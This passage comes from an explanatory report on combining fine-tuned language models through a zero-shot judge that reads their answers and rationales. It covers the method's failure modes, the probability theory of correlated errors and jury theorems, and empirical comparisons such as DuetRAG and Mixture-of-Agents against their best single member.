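# Combining fine-tuned models through a zero-shot judge that reads their answers and rationales: how it works and how it fails

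## How the arrangement works

A large language model is a program that learns from a large body of text and can then answer questions and follow instructions in ordinary language. Models learn different things and make different mistakes, so developers sometimes put the same question to several of them and combine the replies. In *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) survey such methods under the name LLM ensemble and sort them by whether the combining happens before the models answer, while they are writing, or after they have finished.

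One way to combine fine-tuned models is to have another language model work from their finished answers. Several models, called collaborators, each with extra training for a task or field, answer the same question and write explanations of their answers, called rationales. Another model, the judge, reads the answers and rationales and gives the final answer. The judge works zero-shot, meaning it has only instructions, with no training or worked examples for the task.

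### Making the collaborators

Fine-tuning means further training an existing model, called the base model, on data for a particular task, field or behaviour. A developer might train one copy of a general model on tax questions and answers, and another on clinical notes. The training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what text it produces. Changing all of them is expensive. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, changed all the weights of a 397-billion-parameter open model, mainly for legal, tax and journalistic work, and estimate that computing for the final training run cost under $450,000.

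Lighter methods leave the base model unchanged. An adapter is a small trainable module added to the network. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, learns a compact correction to the weights while the original weights stay fixed, as *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) explains. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, the specialised model uses W + BA in its place, where B has few columns and A has few rows. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold about 131,000, less than one per cent of that. One machine can therefore keep a single base model and many adapters in memory. *Adaptive Minds* (2025) trained adapters for several fields on small open models and ran its experiments on a single graphics processor.

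Fine-tuning can also harm a model. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2025) warn in *When One LLM Drools, Multi-LLM Collaboration Rules* that training a model to fix one weakness may make it lose other skills. Experiments in *Learning to Select, Not Relearn* (2026) showed that conventional fine-tuning can degrade the reasoning of large models that already follow instructions well. This matters more here than in most uses because the judge reads the reasoning, and a specialist may have learned the right answers in its field but still explain them badly.

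### What the judge reads

Each collaborator returns an answer and a rationale, which is text the model generates to support its answer. The rationale does not necessarily describe how the model reached that answer. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* that a rationale may still contain logical errors when its answer matches the answer key. They treat an answer and its rationale together as one candidate. The candidate pool is all the candidates available to the judge for one question.

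*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) writes J(q, a) for a judge that sees a question q and an answer a, and J(q, a, r) for one that also sees the reasoning r. Both output 1 for "correct" or 0 for "incorrect". The judge in the present arrangement instead takes the question and n pairs of answers and reasoning, (a₁, r₁) to (aₙ, rₙ), and outputs an answer to the question.

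### One run, with an invented example

In an invented example, which is not medical advice, a child weighs 20 kg and receives 15 mg/kg of a medicine every six hours, and the question is how much the child receives per day. A short program sends this question to three fine-tuned models, with the same instruction to answer and explain the answer. Each model responds without access to the others' replies. Two answer 300 mg, which is only a single dose, and the third answers 1,200 mg.

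The program then splits each reply into answer and rationale, removes the models' names and shuffles the order. It does this because language models are biased judges. Ji and colleagues list a candidate's position, its length and the judge's preference for its own writing among the known influences. Shuffling keeps any one collaborator from always coming first, and removing names hides the obvious clues to authorship, but neither step corrects for length. Finally, the program puts the pieces into a prompt, which might read as follows.

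> Three assistants answered the question below. Any of them may be wrong, even if they agree. Work out what the question asks for, check each explanation against it, then give one final answer and a short reason.
>
> Question: A child weighs 20 kg and receives 15 mg/kg of a medicine every six hours. What is the daily total?
>
> Candidate A. Answer: 300 mg. Explanation: The dose is 15 mg for each kilogram, and 15 × 20 = 300.
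>
> Candidate B. Answer: 1,200 mg. Explanation: One dose is 15 × 20 = 300 mg. Every six hours means four doses a day, and 4 × 300 = 1,200.
>
> Candidate C. Answer: 300 mg. Explanation: Multiply the weight by the dose, 20 × 15 = 300.

The judge's prompt in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) lists each model's chosen option and reasoning. The judge must give the correct option, a mark of 0 or 1 for each model's correctness, and a mark from 0 to 5 for each model's reasoning. It must reply in a strict format so that software can read the reply. In *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (2026), an entry to a biomedical question-answering contest, the judge also receives passages retrieved by a search step and any available reference answers, which don't exist for new questions in ordinary use.

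A majority vote, which reports the most frequent answer without reading any rationale, gives 300 mg. A judge that checks the steps gives 1,200 mg. Candidate B's rationale starts with the same calculation as the other two and then works out the daily total, which is necessary because the question says "every six hours" and "daily". B is an outnumbered correct answer, meaning a correct answer in the pool with fewer supporters than a wrong one. The example also counts towards the pool's coverage, the share of questions that at least one collaborator answers correctly.

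In another version of this example, the question, the three answers and the number of candidates giving each answer stay the same, and only the rationales change. Candidate A's rationale is that weight-based prescribing sets a child's total daily dose, so 15 mg/kg allows a 20 kg child 300 mg a day, and that the six-hourly schedule spreads this amount evenly to keep the blood level steady. Candidate C's rationale is the same in different words, and candidate B's is just "300 × 4".

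The judge can now easily choose the wrong answer. The arithmetic in both wrong rationales is correct, so checking it won't reveal the mistake, which is the claim about what 15 mg/kg refers to. That claim comes with a plausible medical reason, and it seems to have independent support because two rationales make it. The correct candidate doesn't explain where its 4 comes from, so 300 mg looks better supported if the judge compares the three texts.

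The judge can still recover by going back to the question, which gives the child's dose as 15 mg/kg every six hours. Many real questions do not contain the deciding fact, which may be an interaction between two drugs or a clause of tax law. A judge that does not know the fact can only check the rationales against each other. Such questions are a large part of the reason for using specialists, so the judge is least able to check the rationales when it depends on them most.

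### Selection and synthesis

A judge can either select one of the answers in the pool or synthesise a new one from the material there, which may differ from every candidate. Coverage is the most that selection can achieve. If all three collaborators had stopped at 300 mg, a judge limited to selection could not have produced 1,200 mg, but a synthesising judge could have noticed the missing multiplication and added it.

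*Compute as Teacher* (2025) reports that answers synthesized from several attempts at a question differed from the majority vote on 5–7% of questions, and could be right even when every attempt was wrong. The candidates were repeated attempts rather than answers from separate specialists. In *Making, not Taking, the Best of N*, Khairi, D'souza and colleagues (2025) object to selecting one candidate because doing so discards useful parts of the others. Their method uses a general model as the judge to combine the most informative elements of each candidate into one answer.

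A judge that writes its own answer can introduce new errors. The judge in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), a system for solving visual grid puzzles, may propose a solution that no candidate contains. It writes the finished grid directly rather than as runnable code, so no program checks the result, and mistakes in arithmetic or in building the grid can get through. Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, also argue that blending all the candidates into one response gives up the advantage of having produced an outstanding one. They found that selecting one candidate worked much better than blending. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, had found the reverse. Both teams combined general models, not fine-tuned ones.

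In practice, the judge often chooses between selecting an existing answer and synthesising a new one. Under one prompt in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), the judge can either pick the best output or combine the best parts into a new one, so the same system may select on one question and synthesise on the next. The two differ little on multiple-choice questions, because the only new answer the judge can give is an option that no collaborator chose.

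### Neighbouring methods

Several other ways of using more than one model resemble this one but work differently. Voting counts answers and ignores the reasons for them. Routing uses only the question to pick one model to answer it, as the software in *Adaptive Minds* does with its adapters. In a multi-round debate, the models read one another's arguments and revise their own, whereas collaborators here answer once and in isolation. Merging weights produces a single model that answers by itself. A judge that only grades models compares their output with a known answer. In *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025), such a judge agreed with human graders on 99 of 100 responses, but its prompt contained the expected answer.

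Few systems have every feature of the arrangement. One that comes close is *DuetRAG*, by Jiao, Cai and colleagues (2024). They fine-tuned two models with LoRA, one to answer from memory and one to answer from retrieved documents, and in some versions they used a general model without further training as referee. By their description, the referee receives the question and the two answers but no rationales. In *When in Doubt, Consult*, Alajmi and Pergola (2025) pass reasons to a judge. Their fine-tuned model detects sexist posts and settles the clear cases alone. Doubtful cases go to a panel of personas, such as a linguist and a psychologist, who debate before the judge decides. These personas are general models with a role written into the prompt, so the judge reads no rationale from a fine-tuned specialist. Most of the evidence on the full arrangement must therefore come from experiments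 on its parts.

### Reasons to build it, and three ways it can fail

Combining specialists is useful mainly because they are good at different kinds of questions. *Getting MoRE out of Mixture of Language Model Reasoning Experts* (2023) describes an early system that made its specialists by prompting rather than fine-tuning, and the gaps between them were wide. On a set of school math word problems, the mathematics specialist scored 61.8% and the factual specialist 11.8%. On a set of factual questions, the factual specialist scored 42.8% and the mathematics specialist 21.0%. When the kind of question is not known in advance, a judge offers a way to pick the better specialist after they have all answered.

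A zero-shot judge also needs no training data, only a prompt. The best selector in that early system was a classifier trained on 1,200 labelled examples, and LLM-Blender, another 2023 system, also trained the parts that ranked and fused its answers. The *BIT.UA* team gives two further reasons for replacing its majority vote with a judge: a judge can mark down claims that the evidence does not support, and it can detect when two answers complete each other.

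The models exchange only text, so an operator can replace one without retraining the rest. *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Model Fusion* (Thomas, 2026) announces a commercial service that lets customers choose a panel of models and a judge to fuse the results. The announcement presents the design as a way to combine existing models, not to train specialists.

Each question requires one call to each collaborator and one to the judge, whose prompt gets longer with each rationale. To justify the extra calls, the combination has to be more accurate than its best single member, the collaborator with the highest accuracy on its own, and three kinds of failure can prevent this.

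The judge may repeat an error from the answers it reads. Feng and colleagues list the spread of mistakes from one model's output to the next as a persistent problem when models work together through text. A judge that would have solved the dosage question alone might take 300 mg from the pool as the daily total without doing the calculation.

The judge may also accept a persuasive but wrong rationale, as with the altered explanations above, even though one of the answers it reads is correct.

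The remaining problem, which arises before the judge reads anything, is that collaborators can have correlated errors, meaning that they make mistakes on the same questions more often than chance would produce. If two specialists were fine-tuned from the same base model, and that model tends to stop after one dose, their matching answers of 300 mg come from the same mistake, although they look like independent confirmation. If the third specialist has the same tendency, none of the answers is right, and the judge can find the right one only by solving the problem itself.

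## What theory says about beating the best member

Whether a judge can beat the best single member depends on how often it receives a correct answer and how often it then gives that answer. A simple probability calculation shows how good the judge has to be, and why it has to be better when members make the same mistakes.

### The break-even point

Let C be coverage, s the judge's success rate when at least one collaborator is right, and g its success rate when every collaborator is wrong. The accuracy of the whole is then

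A = C·s + (1 − C)·g.

A judge limited to selection has g = 0, while one that can write its own answer may have a higher g.

If the best single member has accuracy b, the combination beats it when

s > (b − (1 − C)·g) / C.

With g = 0, this becomes s > b/C. A judge that always copied the best member would score s = b/C, so the judge must do better than copying to meet the condition.

If three members are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are wrong on 0.3³ = 2.7% of questions. Coverage is therefore 97.3%, and to beat the best member, a selecting judge needs s, its accuracy on the covered questions, to be above 0.70/0.973, or about 72%. A majority vote is right when at least two members are right, which happens on 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4% of questions. Exactly one member is right on another 18.9% of questions, and a selecting judge can beat the vote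 only by getting some of those right.

Suppose that a shared cause, such as a misconception inherited from a common base model, makes all three models wrong on 20% of questions. On the other 80%, each is right 87.5% of the time, independently of the others. Each model's accuracy is still 0.8 × 0.875 = 70%. The vote's accuracy falls only slightly, to about 76.6%. But coverage drops to 0.8 × (1 − 0.125³), or about 79.8%, so the judge now needs s above about 88%. The correct answer is outnumbered on only 3.3% of questions, so even a perfect selecting judge would gain only about three points over the vote.

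The judge's own ability to solve problems matters much more in this second case. If it answers a quarter of the uncovered questions correctly (g = 0.25), the required s falls from 88% to 81%. With independent errors, the same ability lowers the required s only from 72% to 71%.

Specialisation can raise coverage. If two collaborators are each right on 90% of questions in their own field and 50% in the other's, and questions are split evenly between the fields, each is right 70% of the time overall. If their errors are independent within each field, coverage is 95%, compared with 91% for two generalists that are 70% accurate in both fields and also err independently. The judge therefore needs an s of about 74%, rather than 77%, to match a single collaborator. This statistical argument for specialists fails if fine-tuning leaves their shared mistakes in place.

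### Condorcet's theorem and dependent votes

The oldest mathematical argument for combining opinions is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its modern form. If a group chooses between two options by majority vote, and each member is independently right with the same probability above one half, the majority's accuracy rises with the (odd) size of the group and approaches 100%. When each member is right 70% of the time, a group of three is right 78.4% of the time, a group of five 83.7% and a group of eleven 92.2%.

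Independence here means more than voting in isolation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people who never influence one another can still have correlated votes because they have seen the same evidence or learned the same concepts. Similarly, collaborators that don't see one another's replies can't copy them, but their answers can still be correlated because they learned from the same training data.

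Dietrich and List (2002), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, analyzed juries whose members all rely on the same body of evidence. That evidence can be misleading, as in their example of the wind carrying an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. Adding jurors makes the majority more likely to reach the best interpretation of the evidence, but that interpretation may be wrong. The majority's accuracy therefore approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. Accuracy in the shared-cause example has a similar ceiling of 80%, with five members reaching 78.7% and eleven reaching 79.9%.

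Other results are more favourable to large groups. In 1992 Krishna Ladha found conditions under which both of Condorcet's conclusions survive correlated votes. Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, summarises them as an upper limit on the average correlation, which becomes stricter as the group grows. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proved that a suitable voting rule still converges on the truth if the average covariance between voters, a measure of how much they vary together, becomes small as the group grows. It is reasonable to hope for this in a large and varied population, but the assumption is harder to justify for a handful of models, especially if they come from one base model.

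Kaniovski also derived a formula for small groups in which correlations between pairs account for all the dependence. For three members who are each 70% accurate, with a correlation of c between any two, the vote's accuracy is 0.784 − 0.252c. The vote is as accurate as one member when c = 1/3 and less accurate when c is higher.

However, the correlation between pairs of members does not by itself determine whether the vote beats a single member. In the shared-cause example, the correlation is about 0.58 and the vote beats a single member, but Kaniovski's formula with the same correlation gives a vote that is right only 63.7% of the time. The table compares these two cases with a third in which errors are independent. In every row, each member is right 70% of the time.

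| Pattern of errors | All right | Two right | One right | None right | Vote | Coverage | s needed if g = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 34.3% | 44.1% | 18.9% | 2.7% | 78.4% | 97.3% | 72% |
| Shared cause | 53.6% | 23.0% | 3.3% | 20.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 88% |
| Pairwise dependence only | 60.0% | 3.7% | 22.6% | 13.7% | 63.7% | 86.3% | 81% |

A vote does worst in the last row, but a judge has more room to improve on it there than in the shared-cause row, because the lone dissenter is often right. Kaniovski also proved that for another family of distributions, correlation has no effect on the vote. Average correlation doesn't distinguish between cases where all the collaborators fail and cases where a correct one is outnumbered, so someone deciding whether to add a judge should count each separately.

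### Why extra members stop helping

The effect of correlation on group size is easiest to see with numerical estimates. Suppose k members each estimate a quantity, their errors have variance V (the average squared distance from the mean error), and any two errors have correlation γ. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are k variances of size V and k(k − 1) covariances of size γV. Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

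γV + (1 − γ)V/k.

Adding members shrinks only the second term. With γ = 0.5, the variance is V for one member, 0.67V for three and 0.55V for ten. It never falls below 0.5V, which two independent members would achieve. In general, no number of correlated members reduces variance more than 1/γ independent ones would.

*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula with one more term, the square of the bias shared by all the estimates, which averaging does not reduce. Amin and colleagues asked people and general language models to estimate what share of a demographic group would find a comment toxic, then averaged the estimates. The models were not fine-tuned for the task, and no judge read any rationales. Averages of human estimates improved quickly and then levelled off, as the formula predicts for correlated errors. Averaging repeated samples from one model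 helped only modestly. Amin and colleagues attribute this to the samples being nearly identical, not necessarily to a high correlation, so a plateau can have more than one cause.

### Choosing the members

If correlated members add little, a developer with a limited budget has to decide which models to include. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, studied this for yes-or-no questions. They represent dependence with a Gaussian copula, a way of linking separate probabilities through hidden, normally distributed scores. When every pair of models is equally correlated, model j's score on a question is

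Zⱼ = √ρ·U + √(1 − ρ)·ξⱼ,

where U is common to all the models, ξⱼ belongs to model j alone, and ρ is between 0 and 1. The model is wrong when its score falls below a threshold, which they set to match its error rate. U works roughly as the easiness of the question: when it is very low, most models fail together. A developer can thus set each model's accuracy and the strength of the dependence separately.

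If errors are independent, the best group of k models is provably the k most accurate. The proof uses the fact that a weaker model is equivalent to a stronger one with noise added. For example, flipping a model's answers on a random third of questions raises its error rate from 20% to 0.2 × ⅔ + 0.8 × ⅓ = 40%. Since adding noise to an answer can't make it more informative, replacing a weaker independent model with a stronger one never hurts.

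The argument fails when the models' errors are correlated, because it assumes that each model's noise is independent. A second model adds nothing if it always gives the same answer as the first, however accurate it is, but a less accurate one that fails on different questions may help considerably. In one medical example from Turkmen and colleagues, four models from different developers, averaging 72% accuracy, together reached the right answer, while a group of mostly related models averaging 81% got it wrong.

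To measure what a new model adds, they use mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If errors are equally likely whether the true answer is yes or no, the gain from adding model j to a group S is

I(Y; Xⱼ) − I(Xⱼ; X_S) + I(Eⱼ; E_S),

where Y is the truth, X stands for answers and E for errors. The first term rewards accuracy and the second penalises repeating the group's answers. The third may seem odd, since it rewards a model whose errors are related to the group's. It is needed because the second term also penalises models for agreeing when they are right. For an exact duplicate the three terms add up to zero, as they should. Mutual information also ignores the direction of a relationship, so the third term is large for a model that is reliably right when the others are wrong.

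The copula also implies a limit on accuracy. Suppose every model has accuracy α and the hidden scores of every pair have the same correlation ρ, which is higher than the correlation between the errors themselves. As the group grows, its error rate approaches Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For α = 0.7 and ρ = 0.5 the limit is about 23%, so the group can never exceed about 77% accuracy. This limit applies to any rule that uses only the models' answers, including the best possible one.

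Turkmen and colleagues tested their selection method on 12 general models that were not fine-tuned for the task, using medical exam questions that were each converted into yes-or-no queries. A statistical rule estimated from labelled data combined the models' answers, without a zero-shot judge or rationales. The five models chosen by their method had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% when choosing by accuracy alone. The best single model had an error rate of about 16.9% in one of the runs, so their method beat it by only about 0.6 percentage points, and choosing by accuracy did not beat it.

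Diversity alone was also a poor guide to choosing models. A method that used accuracy and the penalty for repetition, without the third term, had added a model with 66.8% accuracy by its third choice. On a general-knowledge test, using all 13 models gave an error rate of about 17.1%, compared with roughly 14.1% for the paper's method with six. Part of the reason is that 13 yes-or-no answers can form 8,192 patterns, too many to estimate reliably from the available data. A zero-shot judge does not need to estimate these patterns, but it also has no record of which models tend to fail together.

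### Weighting votes by accuracy and agreement

A majority vote treats a strong model and a weak one alike. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, derived better weights for questions with K options. If errors are independent once the correct answer is given, the best weight for a model with accuracy x is

w = ln((K − 1)x / (1 − x)).

The weighted vote is more accurate than the best member when that member's weight is smaller than the combined weight of the others. Suppose one specialist is right 90% of the time and two other models are each right 60% of the time. With two options the weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, so the best possible vote follows the specialist. An unweighted vote would score 79.2%, which is worse than the specialist alone. With ten options the weights are 4.39, 2.60 and 2.60, and the two weaker models can outvote the specialist when they agree, because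 they are unlikely to choose the same wrong answer out of nine by coincidence. If they share a misconception, though, they will agree on wrong answers more often and the weights will be wrong.

Calculating these weights requires each model's accuracy, which is normally measured on questions with known answers. Ai and colleagues instead use second-order information, meaning how the models' answers relate to one another. When each question has two options, two models with accuracies x and y and independent errors agree with probability xy + (1 − x)(1 − y). Doubling that and subtracting one gives (2x − 1)(2y − 1). Three models give three such equations, one for each pair, which is enough to find all three accuracies without any known answers, provided each model does better than chance.

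Shared errors can make this estimate rank the models in the wrong order. Suppose two models are identical and right 70% of the time, while a third is independent and right 80% of the time. The first two always agree, and each agrees with the third on 62% of questions. The equations then give an accuracy of 100% for the identical pair and 62% for the third, even though the third is the best. A zero-shot judge that treats agreement as confirmation would make much the same mistake.

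Ai and colleagues also propose a rule that uses agreement directly, called inverse surprising popularity. Each option's score is its number of votes minus the number that the models' usual agreement patterns would predict if the other models had answered differently. They prove that the correct option's expected lead is at least as large under this rule as under a majority vote. In a simulation with two options and four independent models of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% accuracy, majority voting scored 85.1%, the best model 90.3% and the new rule 90.5%. With four options, majority voting scored 92.6% and the new rule 94.5%.

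On real questions, the gains over the best member were small or negative. Ai and colleagues combined the answers of four general models. They did not fine-tune the models for the task or use a judge or rationales. Their best method scored 73.7% on a set of preference judgments, compared with 73.1% for the best single model, and 85.8% on a maternal-health prediction task, compared with 85.3%. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, their best method scored 90.4%, below the best single model's 91.0%. When they added four weaker models from the same families, their best method's MMLU score fell to 88.6%.

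Another test used a harder subset of MMLU, made up of questions on which at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option. Majority voting scored 17.2%, and the weighted vote scored 24.8%, about the same as guessing among four options. Weights based on past performance don't show whether a usually reliable model is wrong on the question at hand.

### What a rationale can add

A rationale may contain that information, such as the multiplication by four in the dosage example. This additional evidence may separate right answers from wrong ones where the votes cannot. The limit that Turkmen and colleagues derived does not apply to a judge with such evidence.

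If each question has two options, the three independent collaborators with 70% accuracy are all right on 34.3% of questions and disagree on 63%. The majority is right on 70% of the disagreements, which gives the vote an overall accuracy of 78.4%. Suppose a judge accepts unanimous answers but reads the rationales when the collaborators disagree, and then picks the right side 80% of the time, whichever side has more supporters. Its overall accuracy would be 34.3% + 0.63 × 80%, or 84.7%.

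The same judge would do worse than the majority vote in the shared-cause example. There the collaborators disagree on only about 26% of questions, and the majority is right on 87.5% of those. A judge that picks the right side 80% of the time lowers overall accuracy from the vote's 76.6% to 74.6%, which is still better than a single member. To beat the vote, its reading of the rationales would have to be right on more than 87.5% of the disagreements, or it would have to identify when to defer to the majority.

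These calculations assume that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the collaborators'. If the judge shares their bias, it will do worst on the questions where it is needed most. In the last row of the table, one correct collaborator faces two wrong ones on 22.6% of questions. If the judge is right whenever at least two collaborators are right, it scores 63.7% before recovering any of the outnumbered correct answers. It has to recover about 28% of them to beat a single collaborator's 70%. A judge that recovers 60% scores 77.2% overall, while one that shares the wrong pair's misconception and recovers only 10% scores 66.0%, below any collaborator alone.

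That biased judge would still have an s of about 76%, even though it fails on nine out of ten outnumbered answers, and it might look better on a test made up mostly of questions that the collaborators find easy. A shared bias also lowers g, because the judge is less likely to solve a question itself when the same misconception has misled every collaborator. Using a judge from another model family may help with both, but only if its errors really are different, which needs to be measured. A later section covers surveys of shared errors.

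### What the models leave out

The accuracy formula is true by definition, so it can't be used to predict s or g, which have to be measured in experiments such as the comparisons of judges on stored answers described later. The three numbers in the formula also change when the pool changes. Adding a collaborator can never reduce coverage, but it gives the judge more text to read and possibly another convincing mistake. In the shared-cause example, a fourth collaborator would raise coverage from 79.84% to 79.98%. If the judge's success fell from 90% to 89.8% as a result, the combination would be slightly less accurate.

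Most of the theorems also assume a fixed set of options with one correct answer. Collaborators that write open-ended answers can be partly right or wrong in different ways, and if three of them give three different answers, there is no majority to follow. A synthesising judge might also combine two incomplete answers into a complete one. The formula counts this success under g, even though the collaborators supplied all the pieces.

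The best single member is a less definite standard than the calculations suggest. Identifying it requires labelled questions, which is why Ai and colleagues leave it out of their main comparison. The model that does best on the test questions may also not do best on users' questions. A combination that does slightly worse than the best member could still be a sensible choice for someone who can't tell in advance which member will be best.

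The calculation with an 80% success rate also assumed that rationales favour the truth on average. If specialists explain common misconceptions more fluently than unusual correct answers, a judge that reads their rationales closely may do worse than one that ignores them.

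## Comparisons of whole systems with their best member

The most direct test of whether a combination beats its best member is to run both on the same questions. Many teams have done this, but few combined fine-tuned models with a zero-shot judge. The results also depend heavily on what else differs between the system and the single model.

### Fine-tuned collaborators and an untrained judge

DuetRAG comes closest to a direct test. Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a small open model, LLaMA2-7B, on 5,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that mostly require combining several facts from Wikipedia. On 1,000 other questions, with GPT-4 marking the answers, the copy that answered from memory scored 23.1% and the copy that used retrieved documents scored 32.7%. They then tried four referees. Two classifiers raised accuracy to 36.3% and 34.7%. The other two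 referees were language models not trained to referee. Accuracy was 33.3% with LLaMA2-7B and 39.3% with ChatGPT-3.5.

Both zero-shot judges beat the best member, but LLaMA2-7B did so by only six questions in a thousand, which could easily be chance. It answered only 12.7% of the questions correctly by itself, so most of its accuracy as a judge came from the members.

ChatGPT's lead of 6.6 points is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may not come from choosing well. ChatGPT was a stronger model and may have known many of the answers itself. Jiao and colleagues don't report coverage or a score for ChatGPT alone. The two members' scores put coverage between 32.7%, if the weaker model was never right when the stronger one was wrong, and 55.8%, if the two were never right on the same question. At the low end, selection could not have improved on the best member, and the whole gain would have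 come from ChatGPT's own knowledge.

The system for detecting sexist posts fits this report's topic less closely, because its judge sees only the doubtful cases and reads the reasons given by a panel of prompted personas. Alajmi and Pergola report macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms and gives every category equal weight. On the yes-or-no task in EDOS, a collection of online posts, the fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.899 alone and 0.921 with the panel and judge. The score rose from 0.628 to 0.742 when the task was to sort sexist posts into four categories, and from 0.419 to 0.590 with eleven finer categories.

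With a simple prompt, the judge model alone scored 0.633, 0.433 and 0.283 on these three tasks. A judge much worse than the specialist overall could still be part of a better system, probably because it never saw the posts that the specialist found easy. The prompts for the personas included definitions of sexism, examples and guidelines based on earlier errors, so part of the improvement may come from better instructions.

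Results for individual categories varied widely. The score for one category with 14 posts rose from 0.100 to 0.933. The score for posts supporting the mistreatment of individual women fell from 0.408 to 0.188, even with the better of two panels. Alajmi and Pergola suggest that the fine-tuned model had learned how the annotators applied the categories, while the personas applied their own standards. This could happen in other fields where the right answer depends partly on a convention. A fine-tuned model can learn the convention from examples without being able to explain it, and a judge that reasons from general principles may then overrule a correct answer.

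### From trained selectors to prompted judges

The two early systems from 2023, *Getting MoRE out of Mixture of Language Model Reasoning Experts* and LLM-Blender, used trained components rather than a zero-shot judge. The best MoRE selector was a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. It beat the best prompted expert by 8 points and also beat a language model choosing among the answers.

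Mixture-of-Agents, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, needed no training. Several general models each write a response, and another model is instructed to use them all to produce one better response. The process can have several layers, with the models in each layer reading the previous layer's output. The last model is a zero-shot judge that reads whole responses, including any reasoning they contain, and synthesises them.

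### Different models or more answers from the best one

Mixture-of-Agents both uses different models and gives the judge several answers, where a single model gives one. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) separated these two changes in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* by giving the same judge several answers from the best model only, a method they call Self-MoA.

One study first tested six general models on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a grader based on GPT-4 compares each response with a reference response. The score is the percentage of comparisons the new response wins, corrected for length. The mixture of all six models scored 59.1%, compared with 53.1% for the best single model. But combining six responses from the best model with the same judge scored 65.7%.

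Li and colleagues' next experiment used specialists, so it is one of the closest to the arrangement in question. It combined a general model with two specialists, one trained for code and one for mathematics. The general model also served as the zero-shot judge and read the full responses. The tests were a corrected version of MMLU for general knowledge, CRUX for working out what short programs do, and MATH for competition problems. Li and colleagues tried 13 mixtures of six responses, varying how many came from each model. The table shows some of the results. Its row for one answer from the right specialist gives the best single-model score on each test.

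| System | MMLU | CRUX | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model alone | 66.2% | 36.3% | 53.8% | 52.1% |
| Code model alone | 60.9% | 49.5% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics model alone | 54.4% | 27.9% | 69.6% | 50.6% |
| Judge reads two answers from each | 67.9% | 42.9% | 64.4% | 58.4% |
| Judge reads three from code, three from mathematics | 65.8% | 47.0% | 67.3% | 60.0% |
| One answer from the right specialist, no judge | 66.2% | 49.5% | 69.6% | 61.7% |
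| Judge reads six answers from the right specialist | 69.0% | 50.8% | 68.4% | 62.7% |

None of the 13 mixtures beat the code model on code or the mathematics model on mathematics. On general knowledge, where the judge was the best member, 11 of them did better than any single model.

In the average column, which weights the three tests equally, every mixture beat the best single model, scoring 56.0% to 60.0% against 54.7%. This supports combining specialists when the kind of question is not known in advance. However, the same judge averaged 59.7% when it read six answers from the code model alone, and only two mixtures did better, by less than half a point.

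Routing each question once to the right specialist gives 61.7%, more than any of the mixtures, and a program can usually tell a Python function from an algebra problem. A judge is easier to justify when it isn't clear from the question which specialist is needed, as with a patient's symptoms that could belong to several fields of medicine. Li and colleagues did not test such questions.

The mathematics results also show that a system can score below its best member when the judge is weaker than a specialist. The general model scored 53.8% alone and 68.4% after reading the mathematics model's answers. The second score is a large improvement, but it is slightly below the 69.6% that the mathematics model scored with a single answer. When the mathematics model also did the judging, the system scored 69.8%.

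To explain why mixtures lost, Li and colleagues fitted a linear equation to about 70 combinations on each test:

t = αq + βd + γ.

Here t is the accuracy of the combination, q is the average accuracy of the models supplying the six answers, and d measures how much the answers differ. They measured d with the Vendi score, which is roughly a count of distinct answers, so six identical answers score 1 and six completely different ones score 6. They varied both the mixture of models and the randomness of the models' output, and rescaled q and d so that one unit of each was one standard deviation.

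On CRUX, combinations with average accuracy one standard deviation higher tended to score 4.5 points higher (α) when diversity was held fixed, and those with diversity one standard deviation higher tended to score 1.4 points higher (β) when accuracy was held fixed. The values were 4.7 and 2.8 on MATH and 2.6 and 1.8 on MMLU. Replacing a strong model's answers with a weak model's raises diversity but lowers average accuracy, and in these experiments the drop in accuracy usually lowered the score more than the added diversity raised it.

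The equation explains about 70–77% of the variation in each test. Giving the strongest members more weight in q raises this to 88% on MMLU, as one would expect when the judge can recognise good answers. The same change makes the fit slightly worse on MATH, which Li and colleagues suspect is because the judge was weaker at mathematics than the best member.

The sizes of α and β depend on the models in the experiment. Single-model scores on CRUX ranged from 27.9% to 49.5%, so differences in quality could have a large effect. If the models were about equally good, diversity would account for more of the difference in results. Li and colleagues tested two general models that each scored about 66% on MMLU. Combining three answers from each gave 70.7%, between the results for six answers from one model (69.0%) and six from the other (71.3%). The Vendi score is also an imperfect measure for this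 purpose, because the theory in the previous section depends on whether the models' errors coincide, and two models can word their answers very differently and still make the same mistake.

### Problems that no member solved

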